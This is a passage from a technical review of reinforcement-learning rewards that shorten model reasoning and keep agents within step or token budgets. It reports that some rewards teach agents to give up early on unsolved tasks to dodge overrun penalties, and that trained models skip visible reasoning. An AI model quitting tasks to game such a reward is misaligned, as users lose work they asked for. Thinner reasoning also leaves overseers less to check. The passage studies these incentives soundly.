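| α = 0.4 | 82.3%, 106 | 83.3%, 1,719 | 51.3%, 9,832 |

Measuring what a length penalty saves requires comparison with a run without the penalty, shown in the second row. On MATH-500, the model trained with α = 0.1 used 1,221 fewer tokens than the untrained model, but training without a penalty alone cut 704. Arora and Zanette suggest this happened because the distilled models had never been through reinforcement learning, or because the training problems were too easy. But on GSM8K, training without a penalty nearly doubled the length of the 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers, from 676 tokens to 1,283, while its accuracy rose from 76.3%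 to 85.8%.

The penalty at α = 0.1 still gave higher accuracy on MATH-500 with fewer tokens than cutting the untrained model off at 8,000 tokens, which gave 88.6% with 3,321 tokens. Fine-tuning the model on its own shortest correct answers gave 78.2% with 1,430 tokens.

Arora and Zanette also prove that, in an idealised setting, the best possible model under their reward loses no accuracy. Their real models lost accuracy at higher values of α, especially on the easier problems. At α = 0.4, the 7-billion-parameter model lost ten points on both GSM8K and MATH-500. Arora and Zanette think the answers shrank too fast for the model to adapt, which is an argument for introducing a penalty gradually. The AIME results are harder to interpret because the test has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points.

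Which answers are compared may also matter. *PACE* (2026) tested a similar penalty, with a mean and standard deviation calculated from all the attempts, right or wrong. Training accuracy collapsed after about 150 updates as the outputs became too short.

A relative penalty is appealing for agents because it needs no target length and GRPO already runs several rollouts of each task. But one agent rollout may be longer than another because a website failed to load or a search returned different pages, and a relative penalty would lower the agent's reward for that. Attempts at a mathematics problem all start from the same text and involve no outside events, so we can't tell from these experiments how much such noise would matter.

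### When most attempts fail

Suppose a problem is hard enough that only one of four attempts is correct, and that attempt took 4,000 tokens. With the simple penalty of 0.0001 per token, the rewards are 0.6, 0, 0 and 0. GRPO gives the success an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58, the same as with no penalty. A success of 1,000 tokens would also get +1.73. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the penalty has its full effect when every attempt succeeds and no effect when only one does.

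Without the division, the penalty does count. The mean is 0.15, so the success gets 0.6 − 0.15 = 0.45, compared with 0.75 if there were no penalty. Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, start from this undivided advantage and blame the harm done by length penalties on two faults. For a correct answer, they derive

advantage = (1 − p) − γ × (L − p × L̄)

where p is the share of attempts that are correct, γ is the penalty per token, L is the length of this answer and L̄ is the average length of the correct ones.

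They call one fault the dilution of the length baseline. The formula compares L with p × L̄, which is smaller than the fair baseline, L̄, because wrong answers add nothing to it. In the example, the only correct answer has 4,000 tokens, so L̄ is also 4,000. The formula instead compares the answer with 0.25 × 4,000 = 1,000 tokens, so the answer loses 0.0001 × 3,000 = 0.3.

The other is that a fixed penalty per token does not adjust for difficulty. Hard problems usually need longer answers, so the penalty lowers their reward the most. Peng and colleagues argue that on easy problems, the same penalty may be too small to remove padding.

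The formula supports a narrower reading of the dilution than theirs. Two correct answers to the same problem differ in advantage by γ times the difference in their lengths, whatever p is. The diluted baseline lowers the advantage of every correct answer by the same amount and makes the wrong answers' advantages less negative (−0.15 instead of −0.25 in the example). It therefore weakens the preference for correct answers over wrong ones without strengthening the preference for short correct answers over long ones.

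Their remedy, called DDCA, calculates two advantages and then combines them:

advantage = correctness advantage − β × p × length advantage

The correctness advantage ignores length. The length advantage compares each correct answer only with the other correct answers, using a sigmoid much as Arora and Zanette do, and is zero for wrong answers. Multiplying by p weakens the length penalty on hard problems. The method does not divide the result by the standard deviation of the rewards, so β still has its effect. If all four attempts are correct, as in the table of easy answers, the shortest gets about +0.39β and the longest about −0.39β. If only one is correct, the published formula divides by zero, and is best read as giving that answer no length penalty.

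Peng and colleagues tested DDCA on a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters. The last column averages these two test sets with two others.

| Training | GSM8K | AIME 2025 | Average of four sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2%, 1,683 | 21.9%, 12,158 | 65.0%, 6,612 |
| No length penalty | 85.1%, 1,921 | 25.0%, 11,202 | 68.1%, 6,061 |
| GRPO with a fixed penalty per token | 76.1%, 421 | 23.3%, 10,160 | 64.6%, 4,747 |
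| DDCA | 85.0%, 1,211 | 26.5%, 9,616 | 68.5%, 4,908 |

DDCA cut the average length by 19% compared with training without a penalty, without losing accuracy. On DeepScaleR, a model of the same size that had already had more reinforcement learning, it shortened GSM8K answers by 60% with no loss of accuracy, but accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 31.1% to 29.8%.

The fixed penalty did the most damage on GSM8K, the easiest set, where Peng and colleagues' argument implies that it should shorten answers too little. With DeepScaleR, it cut answers from 1,700 tokens to 224, and accuracy fell from 86.9% to 77.2%. That looks much more like the effect of dividing by the standard deviation, which standard GRPO does but their analysis leaves out. Part of DDCA's advantage over the fixed penalty may therefore come from dropping the division.

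They also removed the parts of DDCA one at a time. Without the multiplication by p, accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 26.5% to 21.9%, the same accuracy as before training. This supports easing the penalty on hard problems, although 4.6 points on a 30-problem test is about 1.4 problems.

The evidence about dilution does not fit the theory well. If wrong answers cause an excessive penalty, putting them back into the comparison should shorten the answers further. Instead, the answers grew from 3,248 to 3,973 tokens on MATH-500 and from 9,616 to 11,111 on AIME 2025. Accuracy was slightly higher on MATH-500 and slightly lower on AIME 2025. The answers may have grown because the diluted baseline does less to discourage wrong answers, which tend to be long. Separating the two advantages seems to help, but probably not for the reason given.

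These faults matter in agent training because agents often fail most of their attempts at a task. A multiplier like p would then protect the rare successes from the penalty, but it would also put almost no pressure on an agent with a low success rate to economise, even if unnecessary steps were causing its failures. None of the mathematics experiments distinguishes a task that needs long reasoning from one that the model is merely doing badly.

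### Easing the penalty on long answers

Ling and colleagues judge difficulty by the length of the answer itself. Their powered length penalty gives a wrong answer 0 and a correct answer

reward = 1 + α ÷ length^γ

They set γ to 0.5, so the bonus is inversely proportional to the square root of the length. With α = 4, shortening an answer from 600 tokens to 300 raises the reward by 0.068, from 1.163 to 1.231. Halving a 10,000-token answer raises it by only 0.017, so the incentive to shorten is much weaker for long answers.

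Under a standardised penalty such as Arora and Zanette's, answers of 100, 200, 300 and 400 tokens get the same four rewards as answers of 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000, and so would four answers that were each one token longer than the last. Ling and colleagues argue that this penalises long answers to hard problems too heavily. They also prefer to add a bonus rather than subtract a penalty, because the reward for every correct answer is then more than 1 higher than the reward for a wrong one. Subtracting a large penalty from a correct answer's reward of 1 can leave a long correct answer with little more reward than a wrong one.

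They trained only on 3,200 GSM8K problems, without dividing by the standard deviation, and compared their reward with Arora and Zanette's on the 7-billion-parameter distilled model.

| Training | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6%, 1,629 | 92.4%, 4,141 | 54.7%, 12,816 |
| Standardised penalty | 89.2%, 226 | 90.7%, 2,329 | 48.7%, 9,721 |
| Powered penalty, α = 4 | 90.1%, 218 | 91.3%, 1,906 | 55.7%, 9,056 |

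The powered penalty was at least as accurate on every test set and used fewer tokens. The headline results for the 1.5-billion-parameter model are less useful because the figures for different test sets come from runs with different values of α. However, the penalty doesn't protect accuracy on hard problems at every strength. At α = 10, accuracy on AIME 2024 fell to 42.3%.

Ling and colleagues cut off every training answer at 2,000 tokens and gave unfinished answers a score of 0. They report no run with that limit but no penalty, so their results don't show how much of the shortening came from the limit.

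The trained model often skipped its reasoning. Only 26 of its 1,319 GSM8K answers had a separate block of thinking, compared with 162 of 500 on MATH-500 and all 30 on AIME. The model adjusted its reasoning to the difficulty of the problems, as Ling and colleagues wanted, but this also leaves an overseer with less to read.

Length would be a risky measure of difficulty for agent tasks. A hard task can consist of many short outputs, as with the robotics agent that used about 400 thinking tokens a turn. If training applied the powered penalty to each output, it would penalize every step of a hard task as if it were an easy question. If training applied the penalty to the total length of the rollout, the penalty would weaken as the task grew longer, but it would also weaken for an agent that was repeating steps without making progress.

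The share of correct attempts and the length of an answer are both indirect signs of whether more reasoning would help. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) proposes a direct check, which sorts the attempts at each question by length and compares how often the longer and shorter ones are correct. Depending on the result, training rewards longer answers, shorter answers or neither, and it repeats the check as the model changes. The method needs no extra attempts, but with eight or sixteen answers per question, the comparison could easily favor the wrong length by chance.

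### Asking for a length

All of these rewards fix the trade-off during training. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, instead trained a model to follow a length given in the prompt, such as "Think for 1,000 tokens". Their "Exact" version uses

reward = (1 if correct, 0 if wrong) − 0.0003 × |requested length − actual length|

If the prompt specifies 1,000 tokens, a correct answer of that length scores 1 and a correct answer of 3,000 tokens scores 0.4. A wrong answer of exactly 1,000 tokens scores 0. The penalty applies in both directions, so the model also loses reward if it answers an easy question in fewer tokens than the prompt specifies.

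The "Max" version treats the request as a budget:

reward = 0.0003 × (requested length − actual length) + 0.5 if correct, limited to between 0 and 1, and 0 if wrong

The 0.0003 is the published value for the Exact version, used here for illustration. With a budget of 2,000 tokens, a correct answer scores 0.8 at 1,000 tokens, 0.5 at 2,000 and 0.2 at 3,000. A correct answer that runs slightly over budget still scores higher than a wrong one, and because the score falls gradually, training penalizes a small overrun less than a large one.

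L1 was trained from DeepScaleR, with requested lengths drawn at random from 100 to 4,000 tokens. At 512 and 1,024 tokens, it was 20 to 25 percentage points more accurate than a method that cuts the model off or forces it to continue. L1 can plan an answer to fit the requested length, whereas a cut-off often interrupts the reasoning. Using 720 tokens on average, L1-Max scored 46.2% across four mathematics sets, compared with 41.0% for a non-reasoning model of the same size that used 752 tokens.

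Training used a limit of 4,000 tokens, although the original DeepScaleR had trained with 24,000. *Stabilizing Efficient Reasoning with Step-Level Advantage Selection* (2026) warns that a shorter limit may lead a model to write less regardless of the length reward. Aggarwal and Welleck controlled for this by training another copy of DeepScaleR with the 4,000-token limit and no length reward. L1-Max matched that copy's accuracy and L1-Exact came within about one point, so training a model to follow a requested length reduced its accuracy very little. Neither comparison shows how the shorter limit affected accuracy.

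Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested a larger L1-Exact model, with 7 billion parameters, on six sets of mathematics, science and coding problems. It used 59% fewer tokens than the original model, but average accuracy fell from 57.8% to 53.7%, and accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 52.3% to 43.5%.

On mathematics, the average length of L1's answers was within about 3% of the requested length, but answers that were too long offset those that were too short. The typical error for a single answer (root mean square) was 18%, and further training reduced it to 10%. Outside mathematics, the average length was off by 20% to 40%.

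This is encouraging for agents, because it shows that reinforcement learning can make a model respond to a stated budget that it would otherwise ignore. But L1 receives a single length budget at the start, and that budget covers text it writes itself. An agent has to revise its plans as tool results arrive, and may have to ration several resources at once. L1's larger errors outside mathematics also suggest that training on mathematics alone would not teach an agent to keep to a budget.

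### Penalising the least useful parts

A penalty on the whole answer applies to essential calculations as well as repeated checks. Li and colleagues' method, Stepwise Penalization, tries to target the penalty more precisely. This report calls their "steps" chunks because they are pieces of a single answer, each about 350 tokens long.

After each chunk, the method computes the average log-probability that the model assigns to the tokens of the correct answer. A chunk's progress is the amount by which it raises this average above the previous best. If a chunk doesn't exceed the previous best, for example because it only repeats earlier reasoning, its progress is zero.

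A correct answer gets a length penalty only if it is longer than the median correct answer in its group:

total penalty = (length − median length) ÷ median length

The method divides the total penalty among the chunks in proportion to exp(−gain ÷ τ), where the gain is the change in log-probability over that chunk and τ controls how uneven the division is. Each chunk's reward is its progress minus its share of the penalty.

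For example, a correct answer of 700 tokens in a group with a median of 500 receives a total penalty of 0.4. If the first chunk raises the log-probability by 1, the second adds nothing, and τ is 1, the second chunk receives 73% of the penalty and scores −0.29, while the first scores 1 − 0.11 = +0.89. For correct answers only, training adds the resulting signal to the ordinary correctness advantage at a weight of 0.3.

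Li and colleagues compared several versions on the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model, averaged over the six sets.

| Training | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3% | 9,988 |
| Correctness, with one penalty for the whole answer | 42.6% | 5,146 |
| Correctness and progress, no length penalty | 45.7% | 6,613 |
| The same, with the penalty spread evenly over chunks | 46.3% | 5,499 |
| The same, with the penalty concentrated on low-gain chunks | 46.5% | 4,367 |

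Rewarding progress produced most of the improvement in accuracy and shortened the answers by a third, even without a length penalty. When the penalty was added, concentrating it on the less useful chunks saved 21% more tokens than spreading it evenly, at about the same accuracy.

The full method also halved the length of the 7-billion-parameter model's answers, and accuracy rose from 57.8% to 59.5%. On Qwen3-14B, the largest model they tried, it scored 77.6% with 4,324 tokens. Plain GRPO scored 77.4% with 6,975 tokens, so the method's benefit at that size was almost entirely shorter answers.

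To test the progress score, they deleted single chunks from correct solutions and let the model continue from there. Deleting a high-scoring chunk lowered accuracy by 11.6 percentage points, a random chunk by 5.5, and a low-scoring chunk by 1.3. The model's probabilities seem to be a reasonable guide to which chunks matter, at least in mathematics.

The idea suits agents because a long rollout mixes decisive actions with wasted ones, and giving every token the same advantage doesn't distinguish between them. The measurement is harder to transfer because it needs a known answer whose probability the model can calculate, and many agent tasks end in a changed database or a repaired program that could take several correct forms. Looking up a file may also be essential without immediately making any final answer more likely. For code, Li and colleagues propose measuring progress towards checkable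 parts of a solution, such as its final output. But they trained only on mathematics problems, so their coding results don't show how well this measure would work in training.

### The best length for one attempt

A penalty that shortens answers can also make them more accurate. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) looked for the length at which accuracy is highest. They trained versions of three models with 1.5 to 4 billion parameters, varying only the type and strength of the penalty. They tested these versions, whose average answer lengths differed widely, on four mathematics sets and, for one of the three models, also on two coding sets.

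In most cases accuracy rose with length, reached a peak and then levelled off or fell. In the clearest example, Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME 2024, the best penalised version scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens, while the version without a penalty scored 19.5% with over 12,000. The distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern with all three kinds of penalty tested on it, and also on code.

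One exception was Qwen3-1.7B, which did as well without a penalty as with the best one, or slightly better. Another was AIME 2025, the hardest of the sets, on which both Qwen3 models kept improving as their answers grew longer, the smaller from 27.4% to 35.6% and the larger from 13.3% to 21.5%. Nohara and colleagues think that even the models' longest answers may have been shorter than the best length for problems that hard. There is evidently no single best length, so a penalty tuned on easier problems could shorten answers to harder ones too much.

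They ruled out two simpler explanations for the peak, using the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Short-answer models process fewer tokens in training, but this doesn't explain their poor results, because the pattern remained when every model had the same amount of training time. Nor does the token limit explain the poor results of long-answer models, because doubling it from 32,000 to 64,000 changed little.

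To find out what does go wrong with long answers, they sampled each problem 16 or 64 times and looked at the most common answer, which they call the mode. Mode accuracy is the share of problems whose mode is correct. Mode leakage is the average share of samples that differ from the mode. An invented example with two problems and ten samples of each shows how the measures can diverge.

| | Shorter reasoning | Longer reasoning |
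|---|---|---|
| Problem A | 9 correct, 1 wrong | 5 correct, 5 different wrong answers |
| Problem B | 1 correct, 9 with the same wrong answer | 4 correct, 6 different wrong answers |
| Accuracy of a single sample | 50% | 45% |
| Mode accuracy | 50% | 100% |
| Mode leakage | 10% | 55% |

The real models showed a milder form of this. As responses grew longer, the most common answer was correct on more problems, even where the accuracy of single samples had stopped rising or begun to fall. Mode leakage also rose, meaning that more samples differed from the most common answer even as that answer became more likely to be right. In several cases leakage was also high for very short responses, but there the samples had not yet converged on one answer, and the most common one was often wrong.

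The best length depends on how people use the model. A medium length is usually best for one attempt per problem. Longer reasoning can be worthwhile when the final answer is chosen by a vote over many attempts, but the total number of tokens is then the length of an answer multiplied by the number of attempts. Sixteen answers of 12,000 tokens come to 192,000 tokens, about 29 times as many as one answer of 6,600.

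Most agents are closer to the single-attempt case. An agent that has sent an email or changed a booking can't make nine more attempts and choose the majority result. Voting also requires a program to recognize matching answers, which is easy for numbers but difficult for complete repairs to a code repository. For their coding tests, Nohara and colleagues grouped programs that gave the same outputs on a set of test inputs. An agent could still vote on a single action before taking it, if the action is important enough to justify several rounds of reasoning.

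If errors build up the same way in a long rollout, agents should also do best at an intermediate length. But an agent can gather new information by taking extra steps, while a model that only extends its own reasoning can't. The peak in these experiments is therefore a reason to look for one in agents, but little basis for predicting where it would be.

Nohara and colleagues also tried a method that avoids penalties by training only on the shortest 8 of every 16 answers. They couldn't reproduce the shortening its inventors reported, and the answers grew longer than with no length control. They suspect that discarding long answers also discards the long failures, which training would otherwise discourage. Lamb and colleagues gave much the same explanation for the weaker results of capped rollouts.

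## Rewards that keep a whole task within a budget

When one budget covers a whole task, the agent has to divide it among steps whose results it can't foresee. It may find at its fourth step that a password has expired, or that the list it needs runs to nine pages, and must then decide how much of the remaining budget to use on the problem.

An agent's best choice can depend on how many steps it has left. Suppose it can finish a task in two steps with a 60% chance of success, or first spend a step reading the documentation and raise that chance to 90%. It should read the documentation if it has three steps left, but start the task at once if it has only two, because reading would leave too few steps to finish.

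Lamb and colleagues at Apple and Oxford provide the most direct evidence on whether reinforcement learning can teach such choices. They compared ten budget-based rewards in otherwise similar training runs.

### A budget that the agent can read

Qwen3.5 models were trained in two environments. In AppWorld, the agent writes Python code to operate a user's simulated apps, such as a music player or a payment service, and each block of code is one step. BabyAI is a grid of rooms described in text. The agent sees only a 7-by-7 area in front of it and replies with one or more moves, such as "forward" or "pick", which together count as one step. A third environment, ASTRA, was used only for testing and has personal-assistant tasks with email, calendars and contacts.

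After every step, the agent sees a line of text showing its remaining budget or how far over it has gone. The opening prompt states the total budget and includes advice suited to the resource. For a step budget, the advice is to put several calls in one block of code. If the budget is in tokens, the agent is asked to decide how many the next step will use and to write that number down first.

Each trained agent handles only one resource, and the reward depends on

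normalised cost = total cost of the rollout ÷ budget

The normalised cost is the amount used divided by the budget, so 12 steps on a budget of 10 and 3,600 tokens on a budget of 3,000 both give 1.2. One formula can therefore serve any budget or resource. It also gives the same overrun more weight on a tight budget, since two extra steps are 20% of a budget of 10 but 8% of a budget of 25.

Lamb and colleagues trained the 9-billion-parameter model in AppWorld with budgets of 10, 15, 18, 22, 25 and 29 steps. They took these budgets from the rollouts of an agent trained on success alone. That agent's median rollout used 22 steps, and only about 1% of its rollouts finished in 10. Each training group contained eight rollouts of the same task with the same budget. A rollout's advantage was its reward minus the group's mean, without dividing by the standard deviation.

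### Four rollouts under ten rewards

Suppose the budget is 10 steps, and of four rollouts of one task, two succeed in 8 and 12 steps and two fail after 6 and 15. If the reward depends only on success, both successes get an advantage of +0.5 and both failures get −0.5, regardless of how many steps they took.

In the table below, R is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, c is the normalised cost, and "over" is the amount by which c exceeds 1, or zero if it doesn't. σ is the sigmoid function. The names come from Lamb and colleagues.

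| Reward | Formula | Success in 8 | Success in 12 | Failure in 6 | Failure in 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trunc | R, with the rollout cut off at the budget | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gate | R within budget, 0 over it | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gate-Neg | R within budget, −1 over it | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Linear-Cost | R − min(1, c/2) | 0.60 | 0.40 | −0.30 | −0.75 |
| Sigmoid | R − σ(2(c − 1)) | 0.60 | 0.40 | −0.31 | −0.73 |
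| Linear-Mag | R − 0.5 × min(1, over) | 1 | 0.90 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Exp-Mag | R × e^(−2 × over) | 1 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| Sigmoid-Gate | R + 1 − 2σ(2 × over) | 1 | 0.80 | 0 | −0.46 |
| Rate, at its maximum price of 1 | R − price if over budget | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Dual, at its maximum price of 0.5 | Linear-Mag − price if over budget | 1 | 0.40 | 0 | −0.75 |

Trunc, Gate and Gate-Neg treat the budget as a hard limit. Linear-Cost and Sigmoid penalize budget use from the first step. Linear-Mag, Exp-Mag and Sigmoid-Gate apply no penalty within the budget and a growing penalty as the overrun increases.

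Rate and Dual add a penalty for going over budget, which training adjusts separately for each budget. The penalty starts at zero. After each batch, it rises if more than 5% of the rollouts at that budget went over, and falls otherwise. For the larger model, it changes by 0.06 × (share of rollouts over budget − 0.05). If 45% of the rollouts with a 10-step budget keep going over, the penalty rises by 0.024 at each update that includes that budget, so Dual's penalty reaches its maximum after about 21 of these updates.

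Under Gate, the mean reward in the example is 0.25. The 8-step success gets an advantage of +0.75 and the other three rollouts get −0.25 each, so a 12-step success gets the same negative advantage as a failure.

Under Gate-Neg, the mean reward is −0.25. Relative to that mean, the 8-step success gets +1.25, both rollouts over budget get −0.75, and the 6-step failure gets +0.25. Training therefore makes that failure more likely. The agent may have tried and got the answer wrong, or it may have given up, which in AppWorld it can do at any time by declaring the task complete. Both get the same reward, so training reinforces giving up along with everything else that ends a task quickly.

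Under Gate-Neg, the advantage of a failure within budget is the number of rollouts over budget minus the number of successes within budget, all divided by the group size. Training therefore reinforces quick failures whenever more rollouts exceed the budget than succeed within it, which is likely at tight budgets and early in training. As the agent learns to succeed within budget, the advantage becomes negative and training discourages quick failures. An agent that has already learned to give up on a kind of task may never reach that point, because when all eight rollouts in a group are quick failures, every advantage is zero.

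In this group, only Gate-Neg rewards the quick failure, but other rewards do so when every rollout fails. If two rollouts fail in 6 steps and two in 15, Dual with its multiplier at the maximum gives the short failures +0.375 and the long ones −0.375. Trunc, Gate and Exp-Mag give every failure 0, but the other seven rewards can rank one failure above another in this way.

If no rollout succeeds within budget, Gate gives every rollout a reward of 0 and the agent learns nothing from the group, even if one rollout solved the task at step 12. Exp-Mag and the other graded rewards still give that rollout a higher reward than a failed one, so the agent can first learn to solve the task and then learn to solve it faster.

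### Which rewards worked best

Training with most of the budget-based rewards did better than training on success alone or not training at all. The larger untrained model, for example, stayed within its token budget in fewer than half of its rollouts.

Lamb and colleagues compared the rewards by pooling eight experiments, which covered two model sizes, each with three kinds of budget in AppWorld and one in BabyAI. At each budget, they measured how far each reward's within-budget success was below the highest achieved by any reward.

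| Reward | Average gap to the best, in points | Best at this share of budgets | Within 2 points of the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual | 2.92 | 10.8% | 38.8% |
| Gate | 3.33 | 12.4% | 39.8% |
| Linear-Cost | 3.75 | 11.6% | 39.3% |
| Sigmoid-Gate | 3.82 | 20.1% | 36.9% |
| Sigmoid | 4.31 | 14.0% | 39.2% |
| Exp-Mag | 4.32 | 7.8% | 22.9% |
| Gate-Neg | 6.00 | 16.1% | 26.0% |
| Rate | 7.46 | 3.1% | 26.0% |
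| Trunc | 7.56 | 6.6% | 20.5% |
| Linear-Mag | 14.01 | 3.1% | 6.5% |

The ranking of the top rewards is not reliable, because most comparisons rest on one training run for each reward and setting. When Lamb and colleagues repeated two of the rewards with new random seeds, the three Linear-Mag runs differed by around ten points at mid-sized budgets, and the Sigmoid-Gate runs differed by a few. The 0.4-point difference between Dual and Gate could easily be chance. Gate is the sensible one to try first because it doesn't need a learned penalty weight or a choice of slope.

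Linear-Mag's poor result is more credible, because Sigmoid-Gate generally stayed ahead of it at tight and medium budgets in the repeated runs. Linear-Mag may do worse because its penalty is small. In the example, it takes only 0.1 off the reward for a success in 12 steps, while Sigmoid-Gate takes 0.2 and Dual up to 0.6, so an agent trained with Linear-Mag has little to gain from finishing two steps sooner.

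Rate's weakness is harder to explain. Lamb and colleagues note that its fixed penalty cancels out when every rollout in a group goes over budget, leaving only differences in success to learn from. That is a good argument for Dual, which also measures the size of the overrun. But Gate ignores the size of the overrun too and learns even less from such groups, and its average gap was less than half of Rate's.

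Before each update, Lamb and colleagues discarded enough of the data with negative advantages to keep it to at most a quarter of the batch. Over-budget steps therefore had less influence than the formula implies, and anything with a positive advantage, including a quick failure under Gate-Neg, had more. This complicates the usual explanation for Gate's lead over Trunc, which is that training can discourage over-budget steps only if the agent takes them.

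Gate-Neg generally had the highest compliance, though no reward had perfect compliance everywhere. Lamb and colleagues suggest that Gate-Neg's heavy penalty makes the agent hesitant near the limit, so it loses some successes to avoid overruns. They didn't count how often agents gave up, so the positive advantage for quick failures is only a plausible cause of the lost successes.

Whether Gate-Neg's compliance is worth losing those successes depends on whether something else enforces the budget. If a program will stop the agent at the limit anyway, an overrun is no worse than a failure, and Gate or Dual is the better choice. Gate-Neg makes more sense where nothing stops the agent and an overrun does real harm. None of these rewards can guarantee that the agent stays within a limit, so a strict limit still needs a cutoff.

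Overruns under Gate and Gate-Neg were comparatively small in these experiments, even though a flat penalty might seem to give an agent no reason to stop once it has exceeded its budget. Perhaps most of the overruns were near misses by agents that had been trying to finish within the budget.

Agents that save steps still lose some ability. When Lamb and colleagues counted every success, whether or not it stayed within budget, agents that used more steps generally solved more tasks.

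### How the trained agents saved steps

Agents trained with Gate, Sigmoid-Gate or Dual saved steps by making more app calls in each one. At a budget of 15 steps, among rollouts that stayed within budget, they averaged between 1.63 and 1.76 calls per step, compared with 1.45 for the untrained model. Training on success alone reduced the average to 1.03, although the prompt still included advice to batch calls. The Gate, Sigmoid-Gate and Dual agents batched more when the budget was tighter, averaging about 1.9 calls per step with a budget of 10 steps and about 1.5 or 1.6 with 32.

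Success-only training probably discouraged batching because it didn't penalize extra steps, and making one call at a time is safer. A mistake in the first call can't spoil the next three if the agent hasn't made them yet.

A budget on steps rewards an agent for grouping actions and observing their results less often. In one BabyAI task with a budget of seven steps, an agent estimated that it needed at most five, sent a seven-move walk to the second door as a single step, and finished in four. The agent gets no new observation between the moves in such a block, and one unrecognised move cancels them all. In an AppWorld training rollout with two steps left, another agent put several delete operations into one block of code, which was efficient, but it saw the results only after the block had run. A designer may therefore want to avoid counting checks toward the budget when they come before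 actions that can't be undone.

Under step and token budgets, the agents generally used more steps or tokens when the budget was larger and when the task was harder. Under a budget for app calls, the number of calls depended heavily on the task's difficulty and little on the stated budget. Batching doesn't help with a call budget because each call counts the same wherever it occurs, and a hard task may need a certain number of them.

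The better rewards also kept their advantage when the larger model was tested with budgets of 4 to 36 steps, a range that extends past both ends of the training range. The advantage held on a harder AppWorld test set with unfamiliar apps, where within-budget success continued to rise as the budget increased past 29 steps, the largest used in training. Without further training, the agents trained with these rewards also outperformed untrained agents and agents rewarded only for success on ASTRA's 3,116 scenarios.

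Lamb and colleagues gave ASTRA the same Python interface as AppWorld and nearly the same instructions, which makes the two more alike. The transfer shows that the agents learned more than a set of AppWorld routines, but it doesn't show that they would use a browser session or a laboratory robot sparingly.

The experiments also did not test the budget line and the advice about batching separately, so the results reflect the combined effect of the prompt and the reward. The agents did little thinking, with an allowance of 768 thinking tokens for the larger model and 512 for the smaller, and token budgets for whole tasks ran from about 900 to 5,200. Text that the agent read did not count toward the budget, although rereading is often the largest expense in real coding work. It is unclear how the same rewards would affect an agent that reasons for tens of thousands of tokens.

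### When giving up pays

Xia, Xie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering for Efficient and Controllable LLM Reasoning* that if training simply adds a penalty for going over budget, a model can avoid the penalty by stopping early on questions it hasn't solved. They propose a reward to counter this incentive.

Suppose a model has used 60% of its budget on a hard question. If it continues, it will end up 50% over budget and have a 10% chance of being right. With a penalty of half the overrun, it would score 0.75 if right and −0.25 if wrong, an average of −0.15. If it stops now with a wrong answer, it scores 0. Stopping therefore earns more reward on average, even though it guarantees failure.

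Their reward also charges for unused budget when the answer is wrong:

reward = 1 − α × (share over budget) if correct, and −α × (share over or under budget) if wrong

They set α to 0.5 and ignored deviations of up to 10%. In the invented example, stopping now leaves 40% of the budget unused and scores −0.2. Continuing still averages −0.15, so it becomes the better choice when the chance of success is above 5%.

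With a budget of 10 steps, the formula gives the four rollouts rewards of 1, 0.9, −0.2 and −0.25. The rollout that failed in 6 steps then has an advantage of −0.56, compared with +0.25 under Gate-Neg. The formula doesn't penalize correct answers for finishing early, so the model can still be quick when it is right.

Xia and colleagues tested this on single answers to mathematics and science questions. They used reinforcement learning to train a small controller that guides a larger reasoning model, which stays unchanged. Before each passage of reasoning, the controller takes the remaining thinking budget as input, selects a strategy such as "explore", "check" or "conclude", and writes the passage's opening words. It can end the reasoning by selecting "conclude".

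They also trained a controller without the penalty for unused budget. The results below show accuracy on AIME 2024, followed by the average number of tokens. The first results column is for the controller before reinforcement learning, when it had been trained only to imitate worked examples.

| Budget in tokens | Before reinforcement learning | Penalty for overruns only | Penalty for overruns and unused budget |
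|---|---|---|---|
| 2,499 | 31.3%, 3,248 | 31.3%, 3,033 | 29.3%, 3,366 |
| 4,998 | 38.0%, 5,403 | 38.0%, 4,549 | 42.7%, 5,451 |
| 7,498 | 52.0%, 7,238 | 42.7%, 5,463 | 51.3%, 6,711 |
| 9,997 | 56.7%, 8,693 | 46.7%, 5,550 | 60.0%, 8,200 |
| 12,497 | 59.3%, 10,174 | 42.0%, 5,814 | 58.0%, 10,012 |

With a penalty for overruns only, the controller learned to give up at about 5,500 tokens, even when the budget was more than twice that. At the two largest budgets, it was 10 and 17 points less accurate than before reinforcement learning. Adding a penalty for unused budget made it use the larger budgets again, and accuracy returned to roughly its earlier level. The test has only 30 problems, each attempted five times, but the pattern in the token counts is too regular to be due to chance.

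As a side effect of this remedy, an agent given an impossible task gets the best available score, 0, by using its whole budget (give or take 10%) before it fails. Yet stopping a hopeless rollout early can save much of its computation. Lin and colleagues found that training on supervised examples, followed by reinforcement learning, strengthened agents' tendency to stop early and to raise an alarm.

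A reward needs to distinguish justified stopping from giving up. Designers can use labels for this when they have them, but the length of a failed rollout isn't enough. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026), which trains models to use live tools, includes some tasks for which the correct response is to call no tool. On those tasks, the model scores 1 if it makes no calls and 0 otherwise. The same approach could cover impossible tasks if the designer knows which ones are impossible.

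### Charging for tool calls without a stated budget

Other methods give a larger reward for successes that use fewer tool calls, without setting a budget. *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Model to Act Efficiently* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) introduced such a reward, called OTC, for models that search an encyclopedia or run Python code.

OTC multiplies the correctness reward by a number between 0 and 1. This multiplier depends on m, the number of calls made, and n, the fewest calls made in any correct rollout of the same question so far. When n is zero, the multiplier is cos(mπ ÷ (2m + c)), where c is the maximum number of calls. Otherwise it is sin(mπ ÷ (m + n)). With a maximum of four calls, correct answers earn the following rewards.

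| Fewest calls known to suffice | 0 calls | 1 call | 2 calls | 3 calls | 4 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
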